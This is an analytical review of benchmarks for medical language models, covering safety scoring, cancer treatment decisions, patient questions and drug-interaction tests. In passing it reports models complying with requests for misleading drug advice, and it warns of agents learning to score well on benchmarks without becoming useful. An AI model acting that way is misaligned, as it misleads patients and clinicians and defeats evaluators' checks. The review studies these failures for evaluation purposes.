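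A committee of clinicians and technical experts agreed on 30 criteria over three rounds of consultation. Seventeen cover safety, such as spotting a fatal drug interaction or remembering a severe allergy, and 13 cover effectiveness, such as following guidelines or planning follow-up. Recognising a critical illness is a safety criterion, so a model can't earn a high safety score by not answering.

Eight of the safety criteria are all-or-nothing. A model that recommends codeine for a child, for example, gets zero however good the rest of its answer is. The other nine give partial credit, dividing the points earned by the points available. In the paper's example, an answer about medicines for a patient with kidney disease can earn 5, 4 and 3 points for three separate requirements, and a model that identifies only the main contraindication gets 5/12, or 0.42. (For the effectiveness criteria, the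 paper gives three conflicting counts of how many allow partial credit.)

CSEDB's total score is a weighted average, with each criterion weighted from 1 to 5 according to its clinical risk. The most dangerous kind of question therefore counts five times as much as the least dangerous, while in NOHARM the most serious harm counts 24 times as much as the least serious. CSEDB also weights types of question, whereas NOHARM weights individual actions. Two wrong answers to the same all-or-nothing question in CSEDB therefore both score zero, even if one would do much more damage.

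Wang and colleagues tested six models in May and June 2025. These are the results for four safety criteria that bear directly on prescribing, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Model | Contraindicated drugs | Dose calculation | Fatal drug interactions | Severe allergies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
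| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The six models averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness. They scored 13.3% lower on high-risk questions (weights of 4 or 5) than on the rest.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. MedGPT came first, 19.8% ahead of the runner-up on safety, and its developer, Medlinker, employs nine of the paper's authors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results look more like a fault in the test than a measure of its knowledge. It scored only 0.10 on diagnosing common conditions, and a technical problem, such as answers being cut short, could cause such uniform failures. Its scores also lower the group's averages.

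The journal version of *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* suggests three reasons for the gap between safety and effectiveness scores: training texts contain many diagnoses but few accounts of adverse events, training for helpfulness puts too little weight on caution, and models handle incomplete information badly. All three are plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test any of them. The gap may also come from the scoring, because safety and effectiveness are measured with different questions and different marking rules. A mostly correct answer gets zero on an all-or-nothing criterion but most of the points on a graded one, so a benchmark with more all-or-nothing safety criteria could show a gap even if models were equally good at both. Rescoring all the answers under one rule would show how much of the gap remains.

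### Potential harm and real patients

Neither benchmark recorded a patient being harmed. Wu and colleagues state that their rates describe the selected cases and are not rates of real clinical events. An omission would harm a patient only if a doctor followed the plan as written, nobody added the missing treatment in time, and the feared complication occurred.

Klaus and MacCarthy overgeneralize from NOHARM when they write that GPT-5.5's healthcare responses have the potential for severe harm "almost one in ten times". NOHARM's questions came from doctors who were puzzled enough to ask a specialist, and the team then selected cases for clinical significance. Most questions from the public are probably simpler, but patients may also leave out facts that a doctor would include. NOHARM therefore doesn't show whether the rate for ordinary users is lower or higher than 8.9%. Wu and colleagues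 warn that the results may not apply to hospital inpatients or straightforward visits.

Another objection is that graders may record an omission when the plan implies the missing step. If a plan for the woman with melanoma said to admit her and treat her for immune-related bowel inflammation, an oncologist would understand that she needs a steroid. A strict grader would record a severe omission because the plan didn't name the steroid. Since most of NOHARM's severe errors are omissions, even a modest number of such cases could noticeably change the results.

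Wu and colleagues partly address this. Their 2025 scoring rules accept equivalent treatments and don't penalise a missing action if a broader appropriate one covers it. The 2026 version also gives half credit for partly right recommendations. They also tested prompts that ask for a complete plan in about 200 or 500 words. General models needed such a prompt to reach their best scores, but clinical tools did not. Some of the general models' omissions are therefore probably due to how they were prompted, and a hospital could reduce them with better instructions.

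The list of possible actions may exaggerate the share of omissions in another way. A harmful recommendation lowers the score only if it matches an action on the list, and the list came from eight older models' suggestions. If a newer model recommends a dangerous treatment that none of them suggested, the grader may have nothing to match it with. Necessary actions are on the list from the start, so the grader can always count one that is missing. Asking doctors to read a sample of the unmatched recommendations would show whether this matters in practice.

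NOHARM also scores combinations poorly because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it mostly treats actions as independent. Suppose a plan for the melanoma patient included both the steroid and the ibuprofen. Together they raise the risk of stomach bleeding, but the plan would gain credit for the steroid and lose only the usual amount for the ibuprofen. This is a serious limitation for pharmacy, where much of the danger comes from combining drugs that are reasonable on their own.

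The ratings also depend on what the raters consider normal care. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings reflect practice at academic medical centres. To reduce this effect, they assigned specialists from different institutions to the same case where possible and removed recommendations that made sense only at one hospital. They also argue that expert agreement is the best available standard for judging treatment plans. That may be true, but three academic specialists can agree that omitting a test is severely harmful even though a rural clinic without that test manages the same patients safely in another way.

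### An average or a limit?

Averages work well enough for ranking models, but they can hide a few severe errors. Suppose one model scores 0.90 on each of 100 cases and loses points only for mild and moderate errors. Another scores 1.00 on 80 cases and 0.50 on the other 20, each time because of a severe error like the missing steroid. Both average 0.90, but their severe-harm rates are 0% and 20%.

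CSEDB has the same problem despite its separate safety score. MedGPT's overall safety score was 0.91, which combines 0.99 for fatal drug interactions with 0.77 for dose calculation. A pharmacist who relied on the overall score would overestimate how safely MedGPT calculates doses.

Averaging over repeated answers can also hide failures. Wang and colleagues had each model answer 60 questions ten times and calculated the expected worst score among *k* answers. If a model gives nine perfect answers and one that scores zero, its average is 0.90, but its worst score is zero. MedGPT's expected worst score fell by about a third when *k* reached 10, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to about 0.4. The worst of ten is a harsh standard for a single consultation, since a patient usually gets one answer, but a hospital that asks similar questions every day will eventually get the bad answers.

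Severe errors should therefore have their own limit, which a model must meet whatever its average. The invented claim about a prescription checker already includes such a limit, since the checker may miss at most 1 in 100 dangerous combinations. The average should stay too, because a model could avoid every severe error and still do a great deal of moderate harm. Needless recommendations also need a limit, or a model could pass by sending everyone to the emergency department. NOHARM counts an error as severe only when all three raters agree, so a cautious hospital might also want to count errors that two of the three called severe.

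There is a good argument for setting separate limits for omissions and commissions. Every severe error of commission, such as recommending the wrong drug, adds a danger that the model would not have created by saying nothing. An omission usually leaves the patient no worse off than if the model had said nothing, unless its confident plan stops her doctor from thinking of the missing treatment. A model that works alone needs strict limits on both. If the model only adds suggestions to a plan the doctor has already written, a hospital could reasonably tolerate more omissions, but not more dangerous recommendations.

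## What decisions should a cancer benchmark test?

Treating a cancer involves a series of decisions, and an early mistake can make every later step wrong. A doctor has to find the right part of the guideline, notice what information is missing, choose among the treatments the guideline allows, and decide whether to act now or wait. A benchmark that checks only the final choice of drug can't show which of these steps a model does badly.

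### One patient, four decisions

Suppose a 61-year-old man has colon cancer that has spread to his liver, and surgeons can't remove it. The referral letter includes his stage and blood results, but no genetic tests of the tumour. His doctor asks a language model which drugs to start.

The model should ask for the genetic tests, because treatment depends on the results. The three most important tests check whether the tumour can still repair copying errors in its DNA (mismatch repair) and whether it has mutations in BRAF or RAS, genes that help control cell growth.

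| Test result | Usual first treatment |
|---|---|
| Mismatch repair doesn't work | Immunotherapy |
| Repair works, BRAF V600E mutation | Chemotherapy with encorafenib and cetuximab |
| Repair works, RAS mutation | Chemotherapy with bevacizumab |
| Repair works, neither mutation | Chemotherapy with cetuximab, panitumumab or bevacizumab |

*The Role of Monoclonal Antibody Targeted Therapy (Panitumumab)*, a review of colorectal cancer treatment, recommends finishing tumor testing before starting any drug treatment. Cetuximab and panitumumab block EGFR, a receptor that passes growth signals into the cell. A RAS mutation keeps the signal switched on downstream of the receptor, so blocking the receptor doesn't help. About half of patients with metastatic colorectal cancer have a RAS mutation, according to *Comprehensive Landscape of Diagnostic, Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers in Colorectal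 Cancer*. If a model routinely recommended panitumumab without asking about RAS status, patients with the mutation would get the side effects with no prospect of benefit.

The results don't always settle the choice. The *Japanese Society for Cancer of the Colon and Rectum (JSCCR) guidelines 2024* list 14 first-line options, several of which could suit the same patient. The doctor also has to decide whether to wait for the results before starting treatment. If the man is getting worse quickly, the doctor may start chemotherapy alone and add an antibody when the results arrive, but if he is well, waiting would do him little harm.

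### The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark (ODBB), which tests these decisions separately. It has 1,586 items based on the March 2026 versions of 69 guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. Another 419 items come from published case reports about colorectal cancer.

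The guideline items fall into six types. In the table, an answer counts as right only if it earned full credit:

| Type of item | Items | What the model must do | Best model's score | Solved by no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted options | 920 | Choose between treatments that the guideline allows | 49.7% | 21.7% |
| Missing information | 348 | Ask for a missing fact, such as RAS status | 24.1% | 47.4% |
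| Handoff | 136 | Move the patient to another section of the guideline, for example when breast cancer reaches the brain | 14.0% | 77.2% |
| Choice of pathway | 110 | Choose a pathway before any treatment, for example surgery, transplant or drugs for liver cancer | 19.1% | 64.5% |
| Unresolved evidence | 69 | Ask for the evidence that would decide between two pathways | 44.8% | 34.8% |
| Single path | 3 | Take the only step the guideline supports | Not given | 66.7% |
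| Case reports | 419 | Name the drugs the patient received | 33.8% | 66.3% |

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions and scored their answers with a program that matched them to reference answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the guideline items, at 37.2%. GPT-5.5, Minimax M2.7, Qwen 3.6-Plus, GLM 5 and GLM 5.1 scored between 30.2% and 32.5%, too close together to rank. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 27.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 23.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 15.8%.

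All nine models failed the same 845 of the 2,005 items (42.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone solved 34.2%, the best three models together solved 50.7%, and all nine together solved 57.9%. The last figure assumes that someone could always pick out the right answer from the nine given. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models share a weakness in judging which pathway applies, and that fixing it will probably take changes in architecture rather than more training data, though they tested neither remedy.

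### Acting too soon, and not acting at all

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a treatment or a pathway on 27% and 33% of items, respectively, compared with 5% to 9% for the other seven models. Zhang and colleagues define a hard failure as acting when the reference answer was to stop, or choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The hard failure rates were 20.6% for GPT-5.5 and 20.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the others.

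Gemini got worse in this respect between versions. Pauses to request evidence fell from 155 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to four with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while premature choices of treatment rose from 48 to 173. Zhang and colleagues blame tuning that makes models more decisive, but they had no access to the models' training and can't rule out other causes. Whatever the cause, a hospital that had approved the older version would have good reason to test the new one before upgrading.

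Some of these hard failures are more dangerous than others. Zhang and colleagues describe the 920 items on permitted options as choices between treatments, but they also count them among the 84% of guideline items on which a model should ask for more information before acting. The scores fit the second description better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 457 of the 920 right but chose a treatment or pathway on at most 9% of the guideline items, or about 143, so most of its correct answers must have been requests for information.

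The paper gives the example of chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colon cancer. The NCCN allows two combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX, and the choice depends on the patient's other illnesses, tolerance of one of the drugs and preferences. A model that picks FOLFOX without asking about these answers too soon but still recommends a treatment the guideline allows, whereas a model that picks panitumumab for the man with unknown RAS status may be recommending a drug that won't work for him. Both answers can count as hard failures, so the 20% rates don't show how often the two models tested would have endangered someone.

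Models sometimes mentioned the right next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it. The rate ranged from 3.1% of items for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. Often, the guideline allowed two or three regimens, and the model listed them but then asked for more information. In other cases, the model correctly identified the deciding gene test but recommended several regimens side by side.

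Zhang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. The description may sometimes overstate the models' knowledge, since a model that lists five treatments is likely to include the right one whether or not it can identify the best one. It may also be too harsh when either of two regimens would do, because a doctor might reasonably want to see both.

### How much of the boundary lies in the test?

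The case reports are the weakest part of the 42.1% of items that no model solved. Their reference answers record what one doctor prescribed, and journals tend to publish cases because they are unusual. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks knowledge of the guideline. The matching is also strict enough to reject capecitabine when the doctor used fluorouracil, a closely related drug. Without the case reports, that share falls to 35.7%.

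Experts disagree too often for a single doctor's choice to be a fair target. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning*, cite a Japanese study in which 12 expert panels reviewed the same 50 simulated cancer cases. On average, their recommendations matched a central consensus 62% of the time. Two panels that reviewed identical cases from a US registry disagreed outright on 21% of them. Both studies were about matching drugs to tumour genes, where the evidence is often thin, so agreement on routine cases is probably higher.

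Zhang and colleagues checked for errors in the reference answers by asking two oncologists to review 80 of the 845 unsolved items. Both reviewers judged the reference answer wrong on two items, and one reviewer did on a third. Outright errors in the reference answers therefore explain very little of the result, at least for the guideline items. Items from case reports make up a third of the unsolved items but only three of the 80 reviewed, so the review provides almost no evidence about them.

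The audit also checked whether each reference answer was correct, not whether it was the only correct one. An oncologist who approves FOLFOX as an answer does not imply that CAPOX is wrong. A generous correction would count all 200 unsolved items on permitted options as solved. That would lower the unsolved share of guideline items from 35.7% to 23.1%, which is still a lot for nine leading models to miss.

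The handoff and pathway items give the clearest evidence of a shared weakness, but this may partly reflect a habit of asking for more information instead of moving forward. The model must move forward on 249 guideline items (16%), which consist of these two types and the three single-path items. Seven of the models moved forward on at most 9% of all guideline items, so they would have failed at least four in ten of the 249 even if every decision they made had been right. Some items may also be unclear. All nine models gave completely wrong answers to nine items, and Zhang and colleagues label six of those "ambiguous routing target".

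A simple experiment could test whether low scores come from habit or from a lack of ability. Researchers could rerun the 249 items with an added line telling the model that the record is complete and that it must choose the next step. If scores rose sharply, a hospital could fix much of the problem with better instructions. If they didn't, the evidence that the model lacks the ability would be much stronger.

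### Do models ask for what they need?

ODBB can show that a model asked for RAS status, but not what it would do with the result. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether a model asks for information and how it uses the answer. Its benchmark, OncoRounds, is a set of 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case has three rounds: a first outpatient visit, tests on the ward, and a final round in which genetic results and the full treatment history become available. In each round, the model can request one piece of information at a time until it decides to give a diagnosis and treatment plan.

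Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 32 models, with 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with 40.2%. The averages show where the models stopped asking:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

The drop in the third round is worrying because the genetic results released then often determine the treatment. Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher overall (correlation 0.69). The correlation doesn't prove that asking for more would have raised their scores, since better models may be better at both. Giving the weaker models all the results without requiring them to ask would show how much of their lower scores is due to not asking.

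Models also tended to keep their early answers. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, it was still not fully right by the third round in 66% of cases. Half of the diagnoses that were right at first were no longer fully right by then, mostly because the standard had risen. In one case, models correctly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia but lost credit for leaving out the genetic subtype and risk group. Those details matter because they can change the treatment, but the models still named the right disease.

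Braitsch and colleagues compare the models to novice doctors who settle on an explanation too early, but their evidence is thin. A language model that reviewed 1,008 written chains of reasoning found such errors in only 8.8% of them, far fewer than the number of imperfect answers. 91% of the reasoning passed a threshold for high quality, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would have missed many of the failures.

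OncoRounds has two other weaknesses as a safety test. Braitsch and colleagues give no scores for doctors, so 68.1% could be well below a specialist's level or close to it. The share of available information that a model obtains is also a poor target for improvement, because a model could reach 100% by ordering every test, including biopsies the patient doesn't need.

### Questions from patients

Patients ask different questions from doctors. For *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) collected 282 questions that patients and relatives had sent to a US pancreatic cancer helpline. One person asked how doctors could confirm that a cancer had spread to the liver after an inconclusive biopsy. Another asked how to decide whether to stop treatment. Cancer doctors in training wrote 3,130 scoring criteria, each specific to one question, and GPT-5 used them to grade answers from 22 models.

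OpenAI's o3 gave the most complete answers, scoring 82.3%, followed by Grok-4 (80.4%) and GPT-5 (78.4%). The lowest score was 46.5%. Zhao and colleagues then checked the facts separately by splitting each answer into single claims and having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look each one up. They counted a claim as false only if both models rejected it. The share of answers with at least one false claim ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

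o3 gave the most complete answers and got the top score, but it made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. Rubrics miss such errors because doctors can't list in advance everything a model might get wrong. One answer from Llama-3.1-8B, for example, described stage III pancreatic cancer as having spread to distant organs, which is the definition of stage IV. A patient who believed that might give up on treatment that could still cure them.

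Longer answers can satisfy more criteria, but they also contain more claims that could be false. The Claude models lost points for completeness mainly because their answers were short. Reporting how many false claims each answer contained, and how serious they were, would be more useful to a helpline than reporting only whether it contained any. The 6.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro also needs an independent check, because Gemini was one of the two judges and may miss its own errors.

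Some criteria award points for things that matter little for safety. In the rubric for a question about taking high-dose vitamin C during chemotherapy, advice to consult an oncologist earns 10 of the 44 points, while mentioning possible drug interactions earns one. An answer that omits the interactions could still score 98%.

Turning on web search didn't improve scores. On 40 questions that called for references, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 66.8% to 63.9% and GPT-5's from 73.8% to 72.8%, though with so few questions neither change was distinguishable from chance. Zhao and colleagues did find that some answers lost correct information when search was on. For example, one model correctly explained the phases of clinical trials without search but left them out with it. Developers who add search to a product should therefore check whether its answers omit correct information, as well as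 checking what the search adds.

### Judging the route to an answer

An agent that orders tests and acts on the results can reach the right treatment in a dangerous or wasteful way. In *PLOS Medicine* in July 2026, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, proposed scoring the whole sequence of steps on three things:

- **Appropriate actions:** whether each step makes clinical sense at that point.
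- **Process safety:** whether the agent avoids unsafe steps, such as recommending a drug without checking for contraindications.
- **Use of resources:** whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures, referrals and costs.

An agent treating the man with colon cancer should order the mismatch repair, RAS and BRAF tests before choosing an antibody. For safety, it should also check whether he can break down capecitabine before prescribing it. It should not repeat a liver scan from last week. An agent that failed on all three counts could still recommend the right drugs, and it would get full marks on a benchmark that scored only the recommendation.

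Scoring resource use would also fix the problem with OncoRounds, because an agent that ordered every test would lose points. But the
penalty is hard to set, because if it is too large, developers will have a reason to make agents that skip tests patients need. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues warn about agents that learn to score well without becoming more useful. Their article is a proposal with no results, so nobody yet knows how well the three measures would work together.

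They also suggest defining a range of acceptable steps instead of a single answer, using guidelines, expert panels and records of real care. *CancerGUIDE* provides some of the data for this. Oncologists marked the path through the NCCN guideline for each of 121 lung cancer patients, so a researcher could see where a model first left it. But they marked only one path per patient, so someone would have to add the other safe paths, or the benchmark would repeat ODBB's problem at every step.

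Zhou and colleagues suggest also grading the model's written reasoning. Clinicians would give up to two points in each of six areas, including missing information, the alternatives considered and the patient's preferences. Any unsafe recommendation or invented evidence would fail the answer outright. They would keep single reference answers for tasks such as staging, where experts mostly agree. Grading the two kinds of task differently is sensible, but OncoRounds shows why grades for reasoning can't replace a check of what the model requested and recommended.

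### When right answers expire

Cancer guidelines change often, so a benchmark's answer key can go out of date within months. In January 2025, the review *Digestive cancers* gave chemotherapy with bevacizumab as the standard first treatment for metastatic colorectal cancer with a BRAF V600E mutation. The BREAKWATER trial then found that chemotherapy with encorafenib and cetuximab held the disease back for a median of 12.8 months, compared with 7.1 months for standard treatment. The Chinese guideline added the new combination in 2025, as *Gastric metastasis from colorectal cancer* notes, and by August 2026 *The Genetic Landscape of Colorectal Cancer* described it as a first-line treatment, an answer that a benchmark written in January 2025 would penalise.

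MedGUIDE, a 2025 benchmark based on NCCN guidelines, may now mark some answers wrong even though they follow current guidance. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current NCCN guidance. Its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer items, for which the guideline hadn't changed. Its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer items, for which Huang and colleagues consider the answer key largely outdated.

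The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same lung cancer items and GPT-5.4 scored 82.1%. If the answer key is outdated, these models may be giving old advice or may have been trained on the test items. Otherwise, less of the key is outdated than Huang and colleagues think. Oncologists could mark the outdated items, and scoring those separately would help to settle the question.

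Models sometimes give outdated advice. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions that included both the current recommendation and one it had replaced. GPT-5 chose the current answer 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Models' accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, rather than dropping suddenly at the date when their training data ended. A developer can't assume that a model knows every guideline published before that date.

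Web search is more useful here than it was for the helpline questions. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini models on scenarios generated from a medical reference work. Search improved adherence to the guidance by only 0.8 percentage points on average in the main test, but by 4.6 points on 630 scenarios about recent changes. An overall average can therefore hide most of the benefit of search.

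A model that has the new guideline may still not apply it fully. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changed recommendations, giving them both the old recommendation and the text that replaced it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, recognised the change 98.0% of the time but fully applied it only 77.9% of the time. Many of the incomplete answers were still usable, since 91.6% of all its answers were clinically correct. The clinically incorrect answers are a reason to test a retrieval system's final advice as well as whether it finds the right page.

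ODBB deals with outdated guideline items by generating them again. Its pipeline takes an NCCN guideline as a PDF, identifies the decision points and the evidence behind them, joins them into a map of pathways, and writes items from the map. Five of the eight stages use a language model, and the other three follow fixed rules. When the NCCN publishes a new edition, anyone can rerun the whole pipeline without writing items by hand.

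This is an advantage over a fixed answer key, but oncologists need to check each new version. The audit of 80 items applies to the March 2026 guidelines, and a language model could misread the next edition. New items also make scores harder to compare over time, because a model might score lower only because the new questions are harder. Running old and new models on both versions would separate differences between the models from differences in question difficulty. Labelling each item with its guideline edition would show which answers had changed.

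The pipeline can't update the case reports when guidelines change, and most of the reports date from 2020 to 2026. A doctor who treated a BRAF-mutated cancer in 2021 may well have used chemotherapy and bevacizumab, the usual choice at the time. A model that recommended today's standard treatment for that patient would lose the point because its answer wouldn't match what the doctor prescribed.

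## How should the detection of drug interactions be tested?

A drug can be the right choice for a tumour and still be dangerous alongside the patient's other medicines. NOHARM mostly misses this danger because it scores each action separately, and ODBB stops once a model has chosen a treatment. A test of interactions has to present drugs together, and its designers have to make the difficult decision of which combinations deserve a warning.

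### How drugs interact

Some drugs change how fast the body breaks down another drug. The antibiotic clarithromycin blocks the CYP450 liver enzyme that clears palbociclib, so a patient who takes both has more palbociclib in their blood than intended, and their white blood cells may fall to a dangerous level. *DDI-fficult Decisions* (Thein Sein, 2026), a training talk for pharmacists on cancer tablets, covers the CYP450 enzyme family and acid-suppressing medicines, which can reduce how much of a tablet the gut absorbs.

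Other drugs interact because they share a side effect. Ribociclib and ondansetron, a common anti-nausea drug, can both disturb the heart's rhythm, and the two risks can add up even if neither drug changes the other's level in the blood.

Drugs can also work against each other. Pembrolizumab releases a brake on T cells, the immune cells that attack the tumour, while steroids suppress those cells. A checker that judged by mechanism alone would warn about every patient who takes both, including the woman with melanoma, who needs a steroid for her inflamed bowel.

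The effect of a steroid on survival during immunotherapy seems to depend heavily on why the patient takes it, as Yiu, Winardi and Lu (2026) explain in *Immunological Drug–Drug Interactions in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*. Early studies of lung cancer patients linked steroid use at the start of immunotherapy, at doses equivalent to at least 10 mg of prednisone a day, to shorter survival. In one of these studies, survival was worse mainly among patients who took steroids for symptoms of advanced disease, such as breathlessness or tumours in the brain. Those patients were already sicker. Steroids taken for immune-related adverse events don't appear to shorten survival.

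A steroid's dose and route matter too. Among 834 patients on two immunotherapies at once, those whose steroid dose for side effects peaked at 2 mg per kg of body weight had a death rate about 66% higher than those whose dose peaked at 0.5 mg per kg. The total steroid dose made no significant difference. Patients with worse side effects probably got higher doses, which may explain part of the gap. Inhaled steroids for lung disease don't seem to weaken immunotherapy.

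A test item that names only pembrolizumab and prednisolone, and expects the answer "interaction", would reward a model for advising a doctor against the right treatment. The test author has to specify the steroid's dose, its route and why the patient takes it.

### The 2024 study of cancer drug names

The 2024 study by Gallifant and colleagues was an early test of how well language models detect interactions between cancer drugs. Its results are dated, since newer models have replaced the three it tested (GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o). It examined whether models treat a drug's brand name and generic name alike. Gallifant, Gao and colleagues (2024) had already examined this using general medical benchmarks. For the cancer study, the team took drug names from HemOnc, an online reference on cancer drugs, and used them in four tasks.

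In the first task, models answered multiple-choice questions that matched 367 generic names to brands and 2,516 brand names to generics. The models got 84% to 97% right. GPT-4o, for example, scored 97.4% in one direction and 94.7% in the other.

A model that can match a drug's brand and generic names may still fail to use that knowledge. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), researchers asked models for misleading advice that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 complied with all 50 requests, even though they could match the names almost perfectly.

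In the second task, which tested for bias, Gallifant and colleagues gave the models pairs of drug names and asked them to label each name with words such as "safe" or "unsafe". GPT-3.5 favoured brand names. Its odds of calling a drug effective were 43% higher for brands, and its odds of calling a drug free of side effects were 76% higher. The two GPT-4 models showed few significant differences.

When the models wrote freely about each drug, the bias reversed and favored generic names. A program that rates text from 0 (negative) to 2 (positive) gave GPT-3.5's answers an average of 0.67 for brand names and 0.95 for generic names. Neither result is much evidence about safety. The rating program was trained on tweets, and it may well rate an accurate list of a chemotherapy drug's side effects as negative.

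Gallifant and colleagues tested three models on drug interactions with 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. They drew the questions at random from a pool of 30,570 built from a database of interacting drugs. All three models scored below 26% with both brand and generic names, and the highest score was GPT-4-turbo's 25.63% on generic names. The researchers called this perhaps their most concerning result and concluded that the models were far from ready to do this task independently.

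The last task was about immune-related adverse events. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote case templates, two physicians checked them, and the team filled in different drugs and symptoms to make 2,438 questions covering 12 cancers and 53 immunotherapy regimens. Each model listed three possible causes of the symptom and separately rated how likely it was that the immunotherapy had caused it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely). GPT-3.5 gave the highest average ratings (3.82 to 3.92), followed by GPT-4-turbo (3.31 to 3.36) and GPT-4o (3.06 to 3.13).

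### A score no better than guessing

A model that picked one of four options at random would score 25% on average. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that score is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points, so guesses alone would usually produce a score between 22% and 28%. GPT-4-turbo's 25.63% is well inside that range.

The advice not to rely on these models was sensible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. If every model does no better than chance, the models may be unable to detect interactions, or the questions may be faulty. The scores also can't settle the study's question about brand and generic names, because chance-level scores will look the same for both, whatever the models' abilities.

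There are good reasons to doubt the questions. The drug pairs came from PrimeKG, a large database of linked medical facts. In *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) report taking the pairs from the May 2021 state of DrugBank, a drug reference, and describe the interactions as "synergistic". A link in PrimeKG shows that two drugs interact but not how serious the result is.

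Gallifant and colleagues scored whether a model picked "the contraindicated drug", meaning one the patient shouldn't take. But PrimeKG records contraindications only between drugs and diseases. Oncologists also combine drugs on purpose because their effects add up, so a pair could be linked in PrimeKG and also be standard treatment. A model that didn't pick such a pair would be marked wrong even though its advice was sensible.

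Some questions may also have more than one right answer. The paper's methods don't explain how the team chose the wrong options, and some of these may interact with the drug in question too. The 367 generic names can form 67,161 pairs (367 × 366 / 2). If each of the 30,570 questions in the pool covers a different pair, about 46% of possible pairs interact. But PrimeKG stores every link twice, once in each direction, so the pool may contain only 15,285 distinct pairs, or about 23%.

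Suppose the team picked three wrong options at random from the same drugs without checking them. The table shows how many questions would have a second right answer, and what score to expect from someone who knew PrimeKG by heart and chose at random among the options that interact:

| Share of all pairs that interact | Questions with at least one "wrong" option that also interacts | Expected score with perfect knowledge of PrimeKG |
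|---|---|---|
| 46% | 84% | 50% |
| 23% | 54% | 71% |

Carelessly chosen wrong options could therefore hide much of what the models know, but they can't explain the whole result, because someone with perfect knowledge would still score at least 50%. The models must also have lacked most of the knowledge in PrimeKG, or something else must have lowered their scores, such as a confusing question or a fault in the program that read their answers.

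The code and questions are public, so anyone can look up each wrong option in PrimeKG. Another easy check is to include the relevant PrimeKG entries in the prompt. If a model still scored 25% with the answers in the prompt, the test would almost certainly be at fault.

### Tests need harmless cases

Every case in the adverse-event task pairs an immunotherapy with a symptom that such drugs can cause, so a program that always answered 4 would beat all three models. GPT-3.5 beat two stronger models, which surprised the researchers, but the result may just reflect a tendency to answer yes. The researchers warn that such a tendency could lead doctors to see these side effects where there are none.

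Negative cases would show whether a model uses the details of a case or flags drug-related problems by habit. In one version of the melanoma case, the woman's diarrhoea starts two weeks after an infusion and her stool tests are clear. In another, it starts the day before her first infusion, and two people in her household have the same illness. A model that gives both versions a 4 hasn't taken enough account of these differences.

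Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, asked 22 models whether each of 200 drugs could make a new COVID-19 vaccine less effective. According to a consumer drug website, 100 of the drugs interact with the vaccine and 100 don't. GPT-4 scored highest, at 56.5%, and nine models scored below 50%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can't deal with new drugs. The scores are poor, but 200 yes-or-no questions give a standard error of 3.5 points, and all 22 scores are within the range that guessing would produce. The task also involves just one vaccine. A model could probably do well by learning a single rule, that drugs which suppress the immune system weaken vaccines, but that rule wouldn't help it detect the interaction between palbociclib and clarithromycin.

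### Newer tests, and what they measure

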